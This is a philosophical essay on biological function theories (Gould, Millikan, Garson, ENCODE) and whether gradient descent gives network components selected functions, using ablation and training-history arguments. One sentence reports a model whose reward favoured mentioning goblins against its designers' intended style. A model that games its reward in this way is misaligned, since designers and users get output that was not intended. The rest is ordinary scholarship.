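In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who assumed that every trait must have been useful for something. They drew a comparison with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the domes rest on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. These spaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

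The hollow along the middle of many snail shells is a biological example of such a by-product. It forms because the snail grows its shell by winding a tube around an axis. A few species keep their eggs in the hollow, but most do not.

A by-product can be so useful that it looks like an adaptation. Godfrey-Smith describes fruit flies that develop faster in warm places and therefore end up smaller. Flies need to be large in dry places because small bodies lose water quickly. In one Middle Eastern population, the dry places are also cool, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the dry places are warm, so the same metabolism makes flies small where small size is most harmful. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to dryness is not a function of the metabolism in either place, because the effect follows unavoidably from how the flies are built.

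Suppose a biologist who knew only the Middle Eastern flies blocked the link between temperature and growth. More flies in the dry places would presumably dry out and die. The experiment would show that the link protects the flies there, but the biologist would be wrong to conclude that the link exists because it protects them.

Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for useful traits that selection did not originally shape for their present use. Feathers are the usual example. Schwartz cites the theory that they first became widespread because they kept animals warm, though some biologists believe they arose for flight. If warmth came first, feathers did not have the function of flight when an animal first glided on them. On the recent-selection view, they acquired that function once better flight began to help feathered animals survive.

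A trait's present usefulness is therefore a poor guide to why it evolved. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) argue that the human appendix evolved because it once housed bacteria that helped to digest cellulose, and that it no longer makes us fitter. They contrast it with the ability to read, which is highly useful but did not evolve through selection for reading.

### One notion of function or two

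Godfrey-Smith accepts both notions of function but wants biologists to keep them apart. A biologist might say that the function of the myelin sheath around some brain cells is to make signals travel efficiently over long distances. This claim may explain why the myelin is there, or it may help explain how the brain performs complex tasks. Because the same claim can correctly answer both questions, it is easy to overlook that there are two.

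Millikan uses ordinary language to distinguish the two notions of function. Clouds function *as* producers of rain in the water cycle, but making rain is not *the* function of clouds, because clouds are not for anything. Bekoff and Allen (1994), an ethologist and a philosopher, at first left the tension between the two notions unresolved, but came to agree that each has a role in biology.

Philip Kitcher tried to unite causal-role and selected-effect function through the idea of design, which may come from a person or from natural selection. If selection has shaped an organism as a whole, any part that helps it meet the demands of its environment has a function, whether or not selection favoured that part. Kitcher's example is a screw that falls into a machine and makes a connection the designer had overlooked. On his view, the screw has the function of making that connection. Godfrey-Smith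 replies that this view confuses luck with design, because it would give the lucky fruit flies' metabolism the function of protecting them from dryness.

Cummins continued to defend a single notion of function. In a 2002 essay, *Neo-Teleology*, Cummins argued that selection is usually between hearts that all pump, some better than others, and rarely between hearts that pump and hearts that do not. Pumping therefore cannot explain why some hearts were selected over others. At most, this argument shows that selection for better pumping explains the details of the heart. Selected-effect theorists can also reply that harmful mutations keep arising, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and that selection keeps removing them, including some that produce hearts that cannot pump.

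Neander takes the opposite view, even about physiology. Whoever is right about the word "function", someone who reserves it for causal roles can still ask why a part exists, and will need evidence about its past to answer.

### Knockouts that change nothing

Gene knockouts, the nearest equivalent to ablation in genetics, very often have no visible effect. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) noted in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* that about 80% of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without any obvious effect when the yeast grows in a rich laboratory medium. Many of these genes probably benefit yeast in the wild.

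One explanation is redundancy. In 1992 Rudnicki and colleagues disabled MyoD, a gene that can turn other kinds of cell into muscle, and the mice developed apparently normal muscle. Mice that lacked a related gene, Myf-5, also formed muscle, but mice that lacked both genes had no skeletal muscle. The two genes resemble the pair of components in the "either" network.

Redundancy is puzzling if selection maintains both genes. If either one is enough, a mutation that breaks the other should not reduce fitness, and over many generations one of them should decay. Both likely survive because each also does something the other cannot. Later experiments showed that MyoD has such a role, since adult mice without it are slow to repair injured muscle.

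Sometimes the organism compensates for the damage. In the mice without MyoD, Myf-5 became more active. Rossi and colleagues showed in 2015 that such compensation can hide the effect of losing a gene. Zebrafish developed severe blood vessel defects when researchers blocked the product of a gene called egfl7, but most looked normal when researchers broke the gene itself. The fish with the broken gene were making more of some related proteins, and the fish with the blocked product were not. Blocking the product did little harm to fish that already had the mutation, so the severe defects were not a toxic side effect of the blocking molecule.

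Laboratory conditions are also mild, which can hide the effects of losing or altering a gene. Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew their yeast in more than a thousand tests, many of them with drugs or other stresses, and found that 97% of the deletions slowed growth in at least one condition. Ruff and colleagues (2015) studied mice in which one developmental gene, Hoxb1, made the protein of a related gene instead of its own. The mice seemed healthy in standard tests. But in crowded enclosures where they competed with ordinary mice for territory and mates, the altered gene's share fell from 50% among the founders to about 42% among their offspring.

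Knockouts can also reveal unexpected effects. Schwartz describes two groups who disabled the gene Syk in mice because they expected it to be important for B cells, which make antibodies. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its work in the embryo and not for its work in the immune system, but the experiments could not measure how much each effect had contributed to the gene's survival.

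### The dispute over ENCODE

A much larger dispute began in 2012, when the ENCODE consortium published its survey of human DNA. The consortium assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome, although less than 2% of it codes for proteins. A stretch of DNA counted as functional if it showed one of several kinds of activity, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a protein, in at least one of 147 cell types. Newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA", the idea that most of the genome does nothing useful.

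Graur and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, accused the consortium of confusing causal roles with selected effects. They illustrated the difference with the heart, which pumps blood but also adds about 300 grams to a person's weight. By their estimate, selection was preserving less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% was functional, at least 70% had functions that no mutation could damage. They compared this to believing that a television set left running for a million years would still work. Without selection to remove harmful mutations, functional DNA would accumulate them until it stopped functioning.

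W. Ford Doolittle (2013) asked in *Is Junk DNA Bunk?* what would happen if researchers surveyed other animals in the same way. Compared with humans, pufferfish have about an eighth as much DNA, and some lungfish have about 40 times as much. If the number of active elements rose with the amount of DNA, lungfish would have far more "functional" elements than we do, and it is hard to believe they need them. Doolittle thought it more likely that much of this activity has no selected function. Garson cites Doolittle's paper as showing how biologists conflate two senses of function when they estimate how much of the genome is functional.

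The 80% figure is also a poor measure of causal-role function, because a protein can bind to a piece of DNA without contributing to anything the cell can do. Counting such DNA as functional is like calling a neuron in a neural network functional if it ever activates. Ablation is a stricter test, because a component counts as functional only if its activity changes the output.

In 2014 members of the consortium replied, in *Defining Functional DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary methods all have limits. Biochemical activity may be noise, knockouts may miss small effects or redundant elements, and comparisons between species may miss functions that evolved recently. They no longer presented biochemical activity as sufficient evidence that DNA is functional. Another group estimated in the same year that selection is preserving about 8.2% of the human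 genome. That estimate would miss any DNA that might be useful for its length or bulk, whatever its sequence.

### Evidence from conserved sequences

Estimates such as the 8.2% come from comparing the DNA of different species. Mutations strike useful and useless DNA alike, but selection removes many of those that damage something useful, so useful sequences change more slowly. For genes that code for proteins, biologists can build a control into the comparison. Some mutations alter the protein and others, because of redundancy in the genetic code, leave it as it was. The ratio is

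ω = (rate of changes that alter the protein) / (rate of changes that do not)

If changes to the protein made no difference, ω would be about 1. Suppose two species differ at 20% of the sites where a change would be silent, but at only 2% of the sites where a change would alter the protein. Then ω is about 0.1, and selection has probably removed about nine in ten of the mutations that altered the protein. A ratio above 1 suggests that selection has favoured changes to the protein.

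This evidence can reveal far smaller effects than a knockout can. In a population with an effective size of N, selection can overcome chance when a mutation's disadvantage is larger than roughly 1/(2N). For N = 10,000, that is 0.005%. An experiment on a few hundred mice could not detect a disadvantage of even 0.1%, but selection will usually remove such a mutation over millions of years. Selection also acts in the environments where the animals lived, rather than in a laboratory.

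Humans, mice and rats share 481 stretches of DNA that are at least 200 letters long and identical in all three species. Chance could hardly have preserved every letter for so long, which suggests that these stretches do something important. Yet when Ahituv and colleagues deleted four of them from mice in 2007, one at a time, all four lines of mice were fertile and seemed healthy. Taken alone, that experiment would have suggested that the stretches did nothing important. In 2018, however, Dickel and colleagues deleted several others and found abnormalities in growth or in the brain.

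Conservation is good evidence that selection has preserved a sequence, but it usually doesn't show why. The sequences that Dickel and colleagues deleted help to switch on a nearby gene in the developing brain. Other sequences that have the same kind of effect vary considerably between species, so this effect does not explain why selection would preserve every letter. In Sober's terms, there has been selection of these sequences, but nobody is sure which effect there was selection for.

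### Comparing lineages and repeating selection

Comparing species that have lived under different conditions can help identify the effect that selection favoured. Caro and colleagues compared zebras with horses and asses to test five explanations of stripes: camouflage, confusing predators, keeping cool, recognising other zebras, and deterring biting flies. Each explanation predicts that stripes will occur with a different feature of the animals' environment or social life, and only the presence of biting flies matched consistently. A laboratory experiment with striped and plain surfaces can show that flies avoid stripes now, and the comparison adds evidence that this avoidance affected which animals evolved stripes.

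The method has two weaknesses. First, the horse family has only seven living species, and related species may share a trait because they inherited it from one ancestor. If the three zebra species got their stripes that way, they count as one piece of evidence, not three. Second, some unmeasured condition might correlate with both flies and stripes.

Family trees and fossils can also show the order in which traits evolved, which knockouts cannot. Many dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers, so feathers probably came before powered flight and did not first evolve because of it. Without this evidence, a biologist who removed a pigeon's feathers and found that it could not fly might reasonably conclude that feathers had always been for flying.

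Biologists can test directly what selection favours by changing the conditions and letting a population evolve. John Endler did this with guppies in greenhouse ponds and published the results in 1980. Male guppies have bright spots, which attract females but also predators. Endler put a dangerous predator in some of the ponds and left it out of others. Over the following generations, males evolved fewer and less conspicuous spots in the ponds with the predator, and more conspicuous ones in the ponds without it. Endler had also lined some ponds with coarse gravel and others with fine gravel. The spots came to match the gravel in size where the predator was present, and to stand out against it where the predator was absent.

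Endler's experiment is close to adding the large green ball and the small red one. Removing the spots from one fish might have shown that they affected its chances of surviving or finding a mate. Endler controlled the predators and the background, and so showed which effects of the spots caused them to spread or disappear.

In Richard Lenski's experiment, which began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to rerun parts of the bacteria's evolution. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in its medium that *E. coli* cannot normally use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount and colleagues revived ancestors from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. A few evolved the ability again, nearly all from samples taken after generation 20,000.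 Some earlier mutation had apparently made the later one possible or more useful. The researchers needed the ancestors as well as the citrate-eating bacteria to learn this.

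## Whether gradient descent selects in the required sense

Predators ate some of Endler's guppies while others bred, so some patterns of spots left more copies than others. A language model in training has no rivals and no offspring. The training program keeps a single set of weights and changes it a little at every step. If selection needs rivals, there may be no answer to the question of what training selected a head for, whichever experiment we use. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

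- A part has a selected effect only if that effect caused some variants of the part to leave more copies than others, or to last longer than others, in a population.
- Gradient descent updates one network, whose parts have no rival variants.
- So the parts of a network trained by gradient descent have no selected effects.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a head is there because it copies must reject a premise, find another source for the head's function, or accept something weaker than selection.

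### Selection without copying

Millikan's direct functions require copying, and nothing copies an attention head during training. Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary. On his generalized theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to be copied more than its rivals in a population, or simply to outlast them.

Garson's main example of retention is the synapse, the junction between two neurons. Synapses do not reproduce, but when two neurons connect to the same target, one synapse may survive at the other's expense. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered keep neurons that respond to both. The synapses serving the open eye seem to displace the others. Garson concludes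 that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, since that is why they outlasted the synapses they competed with.

A theory of function that allows both retention and copying meets Garson's three requirements just as well as the traditional theory, which allows only copying. Anyone who accepts the traditional theory because it meets those requirements should therefore accept the wider one.

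However, a weight that moves from 0.500 to 0.480 has not outlasted anything. The closest case Garson discusses is Hebb's rule, which says that a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another. Garson argues that this rule alone does not create new functions, because it involves no selection. Gradient descent also strengthens and weakens connections without removing any, so his conclusion seems to apply to it too.

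Hebb's rule strengthens a connection regardless of the results, but a gradient update depends on how the connection affects the loss. We can therefore explain why a weight is large by citing something it does, which is the kind of explanation Garson wants from a theory of function. His argument against requiring copying also seems to count against requiring a rival.

### Rocks on a beach

Garson stops where he does because of a counterexample involving rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet biologists do not say that hardness has a function in rocks, or that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances, and that scattered rocks erode independently. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the waves grind the hard ones against the soft. Garson replied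 that each rock in the pile affects only its neighbours, while members of a population interact with many others. Critics answered with rocks crashing down a mountainside and rocks in a tumbler, where each rock can hit many others.

In 2024 Garson replied to three of these critics, including Brandon Conley and Pierrick Bourrat. Conley wanted to restore the copying requirement. Garson replied that copying lets in odd cases too. If an imaginary machine duplicated any ball bearing that fell into a gap, and smooth ones tended to fall in, smoothness would have a function. Bourrat objected that Garson had picked one of several definitions of a population. Biologists also call the wolves within Idaho's borders a population, for example. Garson admitted that he had not justified his choice. He now argued that whether animals interact is a fact about the world, while a boundary on a map depends on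 what someone wants to study.

Garson revised his theory in response to an objection from Peter Schulte. Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, each harming the others by doing what helps itself. A hard rock grinding down a soft one doesn't meet this condition, because the hard rock gains nothing. Garson agreed with the main idea but thought that competition needs something to compete for, and that cooperation should count as well. In the revised theory, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing, because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it.

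This revision excludes rocks, but it comes closer to including attention heads. Heads share something like a limited resource, the error that remains to be corrected. When a model gives the right token a probability of *p*, the gradient pushes that token's logit upwards with strength 1 − *p*. The push is 0.75 when *p* is 0.25, but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Once one head has learned to predict repeated names, other heads that could have learned to do this get a much weaker push. Heads can also cooperate, as the two that perform induction together do.

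Heads lack differential persistence, because every head is still there at the end of training, however little it does. The same is true of weights, so under all of these versions of the theory, training does not give a weight a direct function merely by adjusting it.

Mechanisms made up of many weights can disappear, though. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised the training examples but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method and lost the memorised answers. If the general method caused this loss by leaving less error for memorisation to correct, the case resembles the kitten's synapses. The general method might then have a function under Garson's revised theory, provided that two ways of adding count as individuals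 of the same type. A head that forms without displacing anything would still have no function under that theory.

### Functions inherited from the training program

For synapses, Conley's alternative was Millikan's derived functions, which a product gets from its producer, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, points out that a producer without functions cannot pass any on. A training program probably has one. Programmers have copied gradient descent from project to project because the networks it produced worked well, which is much like the history Millikan requires for a direct function. A trained language model would then have the derived function of predicting text. But so far every head would have the same function of lowering the loss, whether it copies names, matches words across languages or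 does nothing useful.

To tell the heads apart, we could say that the training program's function is to fit parts to whatever regularities the data contain. Roloff says something similar about concepts. If people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they encounter, the concept of democracy can have the function of storing information about democracies, even though democracy had no role in human evolution. Likewise, a head's function would be to exploit the regularity that training fitted it to. This function would derive from the training program's, so the head would not need to have had rivals. But we would still have to examine the head's training history to find out which regularity it was fitted to.

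### Functions from designers

Garson's theory is about biological functions and does not cover artefacts such as a hammer, which has a function because somebody made it for driving nails. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) suggests that AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, through the many choices their designers make. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) treats deep networks as mechanisms with purposes because people design computing systems to compute. But Rabiza observes that parts of a network often develop roles the designers did not anticipate.

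Intentions therefore give the network a function, but rarely give one to an individual head. Nobody chose, for example, to have a head that groups "March fish" with other lines of the same kind. The compiled transformers in Miller and colleagues' study are an exception, because somebody chose the algorithm and a compiler turned it into weights.

Even for tools, people disagree about how much function depends on intentions. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online forum discussion between Ramana, Steve and John, Steve holds that a hammer's function is relative to what people intend. On his view, if its owner starts using it only as a doorstop, there may be no deep fact about whether its function has changed. Ramana thinks that something about the hammer itself gives it its function, however it came to exist.

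John offers an account of purpose that doesn't depend on history. Sometimes the shortest description of an object has the form "whatever best achieves this goal within these limits". John's example is a network trained to play Go. Stating its design and training goal would be much shorter than listing all its weights, although the description would still have to include some randomness from the starting weights. An exact duplicate assembled by chance would have the same short description and so the same purpose.

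On this view, we could in principle discover a purpose by studying the finished object. But Steve points out that we can also compress the description of a rock by citing the conditions that formed it, and a rock has no purpose. The proposal also seems to suit whole networks better than their parts. Knowing the training goal may help us describe all the weights of a Go network, but we can't learn from it which effect of a single neuron mattered.

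### Trained functions and directed change

Some philosophers already ascribe functions to language models on the basis of training. They are interested in teleosemantics, the view that what an internal state represents depends partly on its function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that weights undergo a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They suggest that a network can come to track features of the world because doing so helps it predict text.

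They also mention that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss. They consider this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics, because evolution and training both involve optimization and both give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Randomness probably does not matter, but the order of events might. Stripes deterred flies first and spread afterwards. Gradient descent computes how a small change would affect the loss and then makes the change. The benefit comes after the update, so it cannot have caused the update.

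This is a problem only for the very first steps of training. The gradient for a head's output matrix depends on the information the head carried on that passage and on how the loss responds to the head's output. If the head carried nothing, the gradient is zero. Once a head has begun to carry the right token's identity, that information is among the causes of the next update. Earlier effects cannot explain the first push towards copying, just as they cannot explain the first stripes on a zebra. Roloff notes that on both Millikan's and Garson's theories, the first occurrences of a trait generally have no selected function.

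Coelho Mollo and Millière think it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but point out that some prominent theories of representation require only learning. They also distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that concern the world, which they trace mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training adjusts the first model to score well. Since the facts help to determine the rankings, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing true statements.

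Such a function can differ from the designers' intentions. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but its reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Mentioning goblins might count as a function of the trained model if training history determines function, but it was a mistake if the designers' intentions do. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to make people seek food, but have learned through drug use to make them seek cocaine instead.

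### Where evolution and gradient descent agree

The analogy between training and evolution has a mathematical side. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple search that never calculates a gradient. At each step it adds a small random number to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the search keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the search is, and otherwise restores the old weights. For very small changes, the average movement of the weights is

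average change per step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

where σ is the typical size of the random numbers. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Individual runs also contain random noise.

Suppose a single weight has a gradient of 2, σ is 0.001 and β is 50. Raising the weight by 0.001 increases the loss by 0.002, and the search accepts such a change about 90% of the time. It always accepts the opposite change. This asymmetry moves the weight by about −0.00005 per step on average. If the gradient stays the same, 400 steps lower the weight by about 0.02 on average, as much as one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Individual runs vary around that average by about 0.02.

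The search needs only one network at a time. Each step proposes a variant, and either the variant or the current network survives. If this kind of search can give a network's parts functions, it seems odd to deny that gradient descent can too, since it moves the weights in the same way on average. However, this match is exact only in the limit of very small changes, and it does not extend to more complicated evolutionary searches in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

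Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with populations instead. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness. The covariance measures the change due to some types becoming more common. The other term measures the change that occurs because individuals change or their offspring differ from them. Frank shows that as a population becomes concentrated around its average, the relation between fitness and the trait becomes a gradient. Natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods then fit one formula, in which change is the sum of a rescaled force, a bias and random noise.

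Suppose half of a population has θ = 0.4 and a relative fitness of 1.1, while the other half has θ = 0.6 and a relative fitness of 0.9. After one round of selection, 55% of the population has the lower value, so the average falls from 0.50 to 0.49 even though no individual has changed. If a single network's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the average changes by the same amount, but no value has become more common. If we treat that network as a population of one, the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

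Frank describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The formula can cover both cases because the size of the change depends only on quantities such as slopes and variances, however they arise. But for a theory of selected effects, it may matter a great deal whether the change came from replacing individuals or from altering one.

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics rather than population genetics, and that Frank's formula classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary process could carry them out. Grimmer instead derives optimizers from assumptions about an evolving population. Its members reproduce asexually, their mutations are random and normally distributed, and their fitness does not depend on how common their type is. Under these assumptions, the average genotype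 of a group of relatives with little variation among them climbs the gradient of the logarithm of fitness.

Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, fits this model of evolution once we add the right kind of random noise to represent genetic drift. Adam, the basis for many language models' training methods, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries earlier movements forward. With these changes, a training run simulates evolution. However, the network's weights represent the average of a lineage, and the simulation never has to create the individual members.

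These results make it hard to argue that gradient descent is too unlike evolution to produce well-adapted parts, but they do not show that the parts have functions. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from earlier work on particles moving under an outside force, so much the same equation describes a speck drifting through a liquid, and nobody thinks the speck's position has a function. Even in biology, an equation for how a trait spreads shows that there was selection *of* the trait, but we need to know what caused the spread to say what there was selection *for*.

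### What a component was trained for

The original argument is therefore partly right. On the theories of Millikan and Garson, most parts of a trained network have no direct selected function. But the argument doesn't prevent us from explaining a part's presence by its past effects, and this is what researchers need when they ask why a head exists. We can define a substitute that does not require a population:

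A component was trained for an effect during a given period if the effect lowered the loss and that reduction explains the updates that built or maintained the component.

An induction head was trained for copying if it formed because copying improved predictions. The mistake about "Mrs Potter" raised the loss, so the head was not trained for that mistake. A head can later lose the ability to copy and still have been trained for it. It can also have been trained for one effect early on and for another later, which is why the definition mentions a period. We can therefore use the definition without settling the dispute between Godfrey-Smith and Schwartz about how far back to look.

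Training records can supply part of the evidence. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed Loss Change Allocation, which divides the change in loss among a network's weights. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient multiplied by its movement. Adding up the steps gives

final loss − initial loss ≈ Σ_t Σ_i g_(t,i) × (θ_(t+1,i) − θ_(t,i))

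where θ_(t,i) is the value of weight *i* at step *t*, and g_(t,i) is its gradient. A weight with a gradient of 2 that moves by −0.02 gets −0.04, meaning that its movement lowered the loss by about 0.04. To get the total for a head, we add up its weights.

The approximation becomes poor when the gradient changes during a step. Lan and colleagues therefore also computed gradients partway through each step, and kept the total error below 1%. They had to calculate each gradient over the entire training set, which is practical for small and medium-sized networks but would take far too much computation for a large language model.

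Their experiments used small networks that classify images. In a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a way that lowered the loss. In ResNet-20, the average weight changed direction about every seven steps. A single update is therefore weak evidence of what a component was trained for, and strong evidence has to come from the total over many steps.

Under one training method, changes to the first and last layers of ResNet-20 raised the loss overall. Lan and colleagues suspected that these layers lagged slightly behind the others. Fixing the first layer at its random starting values did not improve the network, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. Loss Change Allocation gives a fixed layer a total of zero because it never changes, though every image still passes through it. The method measures how changes to a component affected the loss,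 which can be very different from what the component contributes to the trained network.

### Dividing the credit among examples

To learn which effect mattered, we also need to know which training examples were responsible. The average loss is a sum over examples, and so is its gradient, so we can divide each weight's total further. With *n* examples, the share of example *k* is

(1/n) × (gradient of example k's loss) × (movement of the weight)

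Imagine a training set of four passages, two of which repeat a name. The learning rate is 0.01, and each update uses all four.

| Passage | Gradient for one weight | Contribution to the update | Contribution to the change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a name | 6 | −0.0150 | −0.030 |
| Repeats a name | 4 | −0.0100 | −0.020 |
| No repetition | −1 | +0.0025 | +0.005 |
| No repetition | −1 | +0.0025 | +0.005 |
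| All four | 2 (average) | −0.0200 | −0.040 |

The passages that repeat a name pushed the weight down, and the lower weight made them easier to predict. The other two passages pushed it up weakly and became slightly harder to predict. If the same pattern held for most of a head's weights during most of the time it was forming, that would be good evidence that the head formed because it helped with repeated names.

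The two columns of contributions will not always agree so well. Real training uses a small batch at each step, so a passage outside the batch can become easier to predict without having helped change the weight. The definition of "trained for" concerns the passages that did help change it. With momentum, a passage can also continue to affect updates long after its batch has been processed. Influence functions, a related method that researchers have applied to attention heads, estimate how a model would differ if some training examples had counted more or less in training.

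### When two effects always occur together

Even a complete record of this kind can't always show which effect a head was selected for. Suppose that people's names are the only words that recur in the training text, and a head forms that raises the probability of the right name. It might have been selected for promoting whatever followed the current word last time, or for promoting names that have already appeared. Both descriptions pick out the same word in every training passage. The gradients, updates and reduction in loss are the same on either description, so the record shows only that the head's weights helped reduce the loss.

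Sometimes we can go further by tracing how the head affects the loss. If its output reaches the loss through two later components, a weight's gradient of 2 might be the sum of 1.5 through one component and 0.5 through the other, and we can divide the credit accordingly. But this doesn't help when there is only one route and the question is how to describe the output that passes along it.

This is Fodor's problem of traits that always occur together. Sober answered that causes determine which trait selection favoured, as the size of the holes does in the toy. The loss helps us less than the holes do in deciding between the traits, because it depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next and contains no term for repetition or for names. Promoting a repeated word or a name lowers the loss only because that word happens to be right.

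The difference must therefore lie in how the head worked while it was forming. If it found its target by matching the preceding word, it would have helped just as much with repeated verbs, so it didn't matter that the words were names. If it responded to names wherever they had appeared, it would have been useless for verbs. We can therefore ask whether training would have built this head if the recurring words had been verbs. Such counterfactual questions are hard to answer about zebras, but we can rerun training with the same starting weights and different text.

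The answer may depend on what we change. Changing the training text also changes the updates to every other part of the network, so a similar head might form in a different layer, or two heads might each perform part of its function. Either regularity alone might also have been enough to build the head. Training would then still produce it if we removed only the names or only the repetition, and we might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To find out, we would have to remove both, just as biologists had to disable both MyoD and Myf-5 before the muscle disappeared.

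## The argument that ablating a finished model cannot reveal selection

Few people who study a language model can rerun its training on different text. Most have only the finished model, though they can ablate any of its components, alone or in groups, on as many inputs as they like. A short argument concludes that even a complete set of such experiments would leave open what a component was trained for:

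1. The result of an ablation depends only on the weights, the test inputs, the score and the intervention itself.
2. Two training runs can end in exactly the same weights.
3. Training may have built the same component for different effects in those two runs.
4. So no set of ablations on a finished model can settle which effect training built a component for.

The first premise follows from what an ablation is, since the calculation uses nothing from earlier steps of training. However, training history can accidentally affect the result of a mean ablation, which needs a set of reference inputs. If these come from the training data, two models with the same weights but different training data can give different results. But the researcher is then using the training data as well as the finished model, and the argument concerns only the finished model.

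### Two runs that end in the same weights

A very small network is enough to prove the second and third premises. It has two inputs, p and q, and a single weight w, and its output is w(p + q). The target is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Run A trains only on the example p = 1, q = 0, and run B only on p = 0, q = 1. Since p + q is 1 in both runs, the updates are the same:

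gradient = −(1 − w)

new w = w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

| Step | w in either run | Loss on that run's example | Increase in loss from setting the active input to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.008 | 0.492 |

The two finished networks compute the same function. In either one, silencing p on the input p = 1, q = 0 raises the loss from 0.008 to 0.5, and silencing q on the input p = 0, q = 1 does the same. Every other ablation must also have the same effect on both networks, because they do not differ in any way an ablation could detect.

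Their histories differ. In run A, every update happened because the weight passed on p, and all the reduction in loss came from p. The finished unit also responds to q, but this is a by-product, since q never occurred in training. In run B, the roles of p and q are reversed.

Anyone who can repeat the training can tell the runs apart. Suppose we replace every example in which p = 1 with a blank one, with both inputs 0. The output on a blank example is 0 whatever the weight is, so the gradient is 0 too. Run A now leaves w at 0, while run B still reaches 0.875.

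The example works because p and q share a weight. If each had its own, run A would end with weights of 0.875 for p and 0 for q, and silencing q would show that it did nothing. Ablation is therefore least informative about history when one mechanism can serve several purposes. Language models have many such mechanisms, such as induction heads, which use the same matrices to copy names and verbs.

### Swampman and untrained attention heads

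Philosophers have long argued about more fanciful duplicates. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact physical replica of him, known as Swampman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an earlier case from Christopher Boorse, in which a population of rabbits comes into existence by accident. Selected-effect theories imply that the organs of such creatures have no functions, and Millikan accepts this. If the content of a thought depends on such functions, Swampman has no beliefs either, even though Davidson's friends would not notice the substitution.

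Many people find this hard to accept. Neander replies that we habitually infer functions from appearances, and that this habit misleads us in cases that never arise in practice. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a replica of his old car in which the needle of the "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, yet we are tempted to call it broken. Another reply compares functions with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, whatever our first impressions.

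The argument about ablation does not depend on who is right about Swampman. Swampman has no history, so the dispute is over whether a thing needs a history to have functions. Runs A and B both have ordinary histories, and those histories settle which input drove the updates. Someone who thinks Swampman's heart is for pumping blood can still agree that p drove the updates in run A.

Real networks can contain something closer to Swampman's heart. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small transformers at random weights. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and lists of numbers into predictions at the end. In one task, the input was a series of markers, each followed by a value, and then a repeat of one marker. The model had to give the value that had followed that marker. Models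 with two layers and a width of 1,024 typically got every answer right. In one of them, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the repeated marker to the right value.

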